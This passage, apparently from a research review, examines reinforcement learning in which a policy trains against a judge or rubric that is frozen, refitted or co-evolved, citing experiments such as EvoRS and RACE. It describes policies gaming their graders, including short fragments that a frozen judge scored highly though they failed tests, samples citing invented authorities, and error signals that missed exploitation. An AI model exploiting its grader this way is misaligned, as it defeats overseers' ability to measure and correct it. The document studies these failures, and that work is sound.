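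In the first run the judge stayed frozen. In the second and third, they refitted it every 25 steps, using a tenth of the policy's recent programs. For the second run, a language model estimated how well each of these programs would do, without running it. For the third, they ran the programs and used the actual results. The fourth run had no judge, and the test results were the reward. All four runs recorded the real test scores, whether or not the policy trained on them:

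| What the judge learned from during the run | Final reward | Final test score | Best test score during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen judge) | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| A language model's estimates | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| No judge, tests as the reward | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The policy trained against the frozen judge ended up writing fragments of about 17 tokens, which the judge scored highly but which almost never worked. The judge refitted on test results still overrated the policy's programs, but by much less, and the programs kept an ordinary length of about 44 tokens. Refitting the judge took about a tenth as many test runs as using the tests for every reward.

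The run with a language model's estimates separates the effect of updating the judge at all from the effect of updating it on accurate scores. The estimates were poor, with an average error of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, frequently correcting the judge with them closed two-thirds of the gap between the frozen judge and the one refitted on test results. But the policy still drifted towards very short programs, of about 24 tokens.

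This second run had no access to test results after the start, but the pair still wasn't closed, because a language model outside it supplied the estimates. What that model had learned about Python didn't change as the policy trained. In a closed pair, the policy or the judge would have to supply the labels, which Reddy M and Karmakar did not try.

The experiment was also tiny. Each row is a single run of 400 steps on one consumer computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Even the policy that trained on the tests finished a third below its best score, so the judge can't be the only reason scores fell. Test results led the language model's estimates by 0.397 to 0.288, but that lead may not hold up in further runs. The frozen judge's fall from 0.617 to 0.063 is much larger, and it matches what Cooper and GAD found when they froze their judges.

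The judge's error on freshly tested programs did not track how much the policy was exploiting the judge, although Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted before training that it would rise whenever exploitation occurred. Across 15 refits, the rank correlation between the error and the amount of exploitation was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect. Regular refitting helped, but the error did not show when it was most needed.

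### What outside labels can correct

Outside labels are expensive for most tasks, so it matters which answers receive them. In an artificial programming language with ten operations, Reddy M and Karmakar found that 300 labels on the programs the judge rated highest improved it more than 3,000 labels on random programs did. This supports labeling whatever the policy is currently being rewarded for, but the advantage disappeared with human-written Python programs, where a single judge had to cover many different problems and 240 labels on top-rated programs were no better than 720 on random ones. They tested two explanations, that the initial judge was too weak and that the labels covered too narrow a range of programs, and ruled out both. It is still unknown when a few labels on top-rated programs can replace many on random ones.

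A developer might use outside labels to rescale a judge's scores so that they match the test results on average. This reduces the average error but can't change which of two programs scores higher, so choosing the highest-scoring program gives the same result as before. In one experiment, rescaling made the worst cases worse. The judge's scores had been too low on average, so rescaling raised them, including those of the programs it already overrated. For these programs, the average gap between score and test result grew from 0.52 to 0.76.

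Showing a language-model judge a list of its past mistakes also raised its average error, from 0.35 to 0.40. Reddy M and Karmakar cut the error to 0.15 by training a small model on the test results, with the judge's score and features of the code as inputs. The judge needed to learn which features of a program had misled it, and neither rescaling nor a list of mistakes taught it that.

### Rubrics that change with the policy

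Open-ended tasks such as writing a short story have no equivalent of running code to see whether it works, so some developers let the rubric change during training and keep the model that applies it fixed. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for writing and role-play. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and a frozen 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model graded its answers. Every five training steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed recent answers and their scores, diagnosed what was going wrong and proposed several changes to the grading. The system applied each proposal to the same recent answers and adopted the best one only if it was better than the current grading.

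GPT-5.4 could change the scoring method as well as the criteria. Li and colleagues show that the method matters, using 20 samples that cited invented authorities or gamed the reward in similar ways. The samples averaged 0.71 out of 1 when graded for overall quality, but 0.42 when points were deducted for specific faults. A new criterion about evidence would have had less effect, because a polished text can lose marks on one criterion and still score well overall.

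GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, three language models that took no part in the training, graded the final policies:

| Reward during training | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| EvoRS's final grading system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

The last row is the most informative. Using EvoRS's rubric from the beginning did little better than the fixed rubric on role-play and no better on writing. If EvoRS had simply found a better rubric, this should have worked at least as well as EvoRS itself. The grading seems to have helped because it dealt with each fault while the policy was developing it.

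EvoRS doesn't show that a pair can stay grounded on its own, because neither source of judgement learns during training. The grader is frozen and has almost seven times as many parameters as the policy, and GPT-5.4's existing standards for good writing shape every revision. Wang and colleagues warn that a reward from a language model inherits that model's blind spots and linguistic biases. The three final graders may share some of these with GPT-5.4, although two of them come from other developers and EvoRS came first with all three. Its lead is large in role-play, but in writing it beats the fixed rubric by less than a point.

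RACE, described in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), has much less outside help. It trains one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics for judging the answers. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model applies the rubrics. The training uses no human labels, reference answers or checkers.

The rubric writer trains on prompts where the old rubric gave clearly different answers nearly the same score. The system takes the answers that scored highest and lowest and looks at the gap between them. A new rubric earns

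new gap / max(old gap, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

where the new gap counts as negative if the new rubric reverses the order. Suppose the old rubric gave a fluent wrong answer 0.62 and a right answer 0.60. A new rubric that widens the wrong answer's lead to 0.05 earns 1. One that puts the right answer ahead by 0.05 earns −1. The rubric writer is therefore paid to make the old verdict clearer, not to correct it.

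If the old scores are exactly equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better. Ties were common, with all eight answers scoring the same in about a quarter of groups. The damage is probably limited, because the rubric writer sees only the prompt and can't tailor a rubric to favour a particular answer, so the arbitrary orders should mostly cancel out. Near-ties are more worrying, because a steady preference for fluent answers wouldn't cancel out, and training would strengthen it.

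Even so, the policy trained with RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 70.1 for unchanging rubrics from the same base model. EvoLM switches between training the policy and the rubric writer every 50 steps. Nearly all of the benchmarks have known answers, in subjects such as maths, programming and general knowledge, so the scores don't depend on a language model's judgment. This is the best evidence here for pre-training as an anchor, because making the old order clearer helps if that order is right more often than not. But the benchmarks don't show whether RACE improved writing or conversation, where the rubrics were supposed to matter most.

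The frozen judge also limits what better rubrics can achieve. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested RACE's rubrics on JudgeBench, a set of tasks for evaluating judges. The rubrics scored 35.0 with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge and 62.2 with GPT-5.4 as the judge. EvoLM's rubrics gained almost as much, rising from 32.2 to 57.9. The stronger judge therefore raised scores several times as much as better training of the rubric writer did.

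### Partners that fit only each other

Two models that train together can also come to depend on each other's peculiarities even when their reward is still tied to the truth. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, studied this in agents that draw short instructions, called skills, from experience and consult them in later tasks. The collection of skills and the policy improve together during training. The reward depends on whether the task succeeds in the environment, so unlike majority voting, it comes from outside the pair.

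Developers usually test the trained policy with the same skills it trained with. Feng and colleagues kept the policy fixed and altered the skills by rewording them without changing their meaning, removing necessary steps, or replacing the advice with bad advice. Across four training methods and six settings, the worst of these changes lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 points, which erased 52 to 93% of the gain from the skills.

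Some of this loss does not reflect a flaw in the policy, since any policy that follows bad advice will do worse. The rewording is a cleaner test because it leaves the meaning of the instructions unchanged. In one set of simulated science tasks, it alone lowered the success rate by 10.9 points from 50.3%. Sensitivity to altered skills also grew during training in five of the six settings. The usual test score did not reveal this, because the success rate with the original skills kept rising.

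Feng and colleagues trace it to the way these methods choose skills. The methods keep a new version of a skill if it helps the current policy, and the policy then adapts to that version. In time, the policy fits the exact wording so closely that any change is likely to hurt. In the 18 comparisons at the end of training, no altered version improved the success rate by more than measurement noise.

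They did not study judges, but a policy and a co-trained judge adapt to each other in a similar way, and the reward during training would be just as uninformative. A developer could adapt their test by rewording the judge's instructions without changing the meaning, or by having a judge that took no part in the run score the same answers. If the policy's advantage over its starting model disappeared, the policy would have learned to satisfy one particular judge. If the advantage remained, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because two judges with similar pre-training can make the same mistake.
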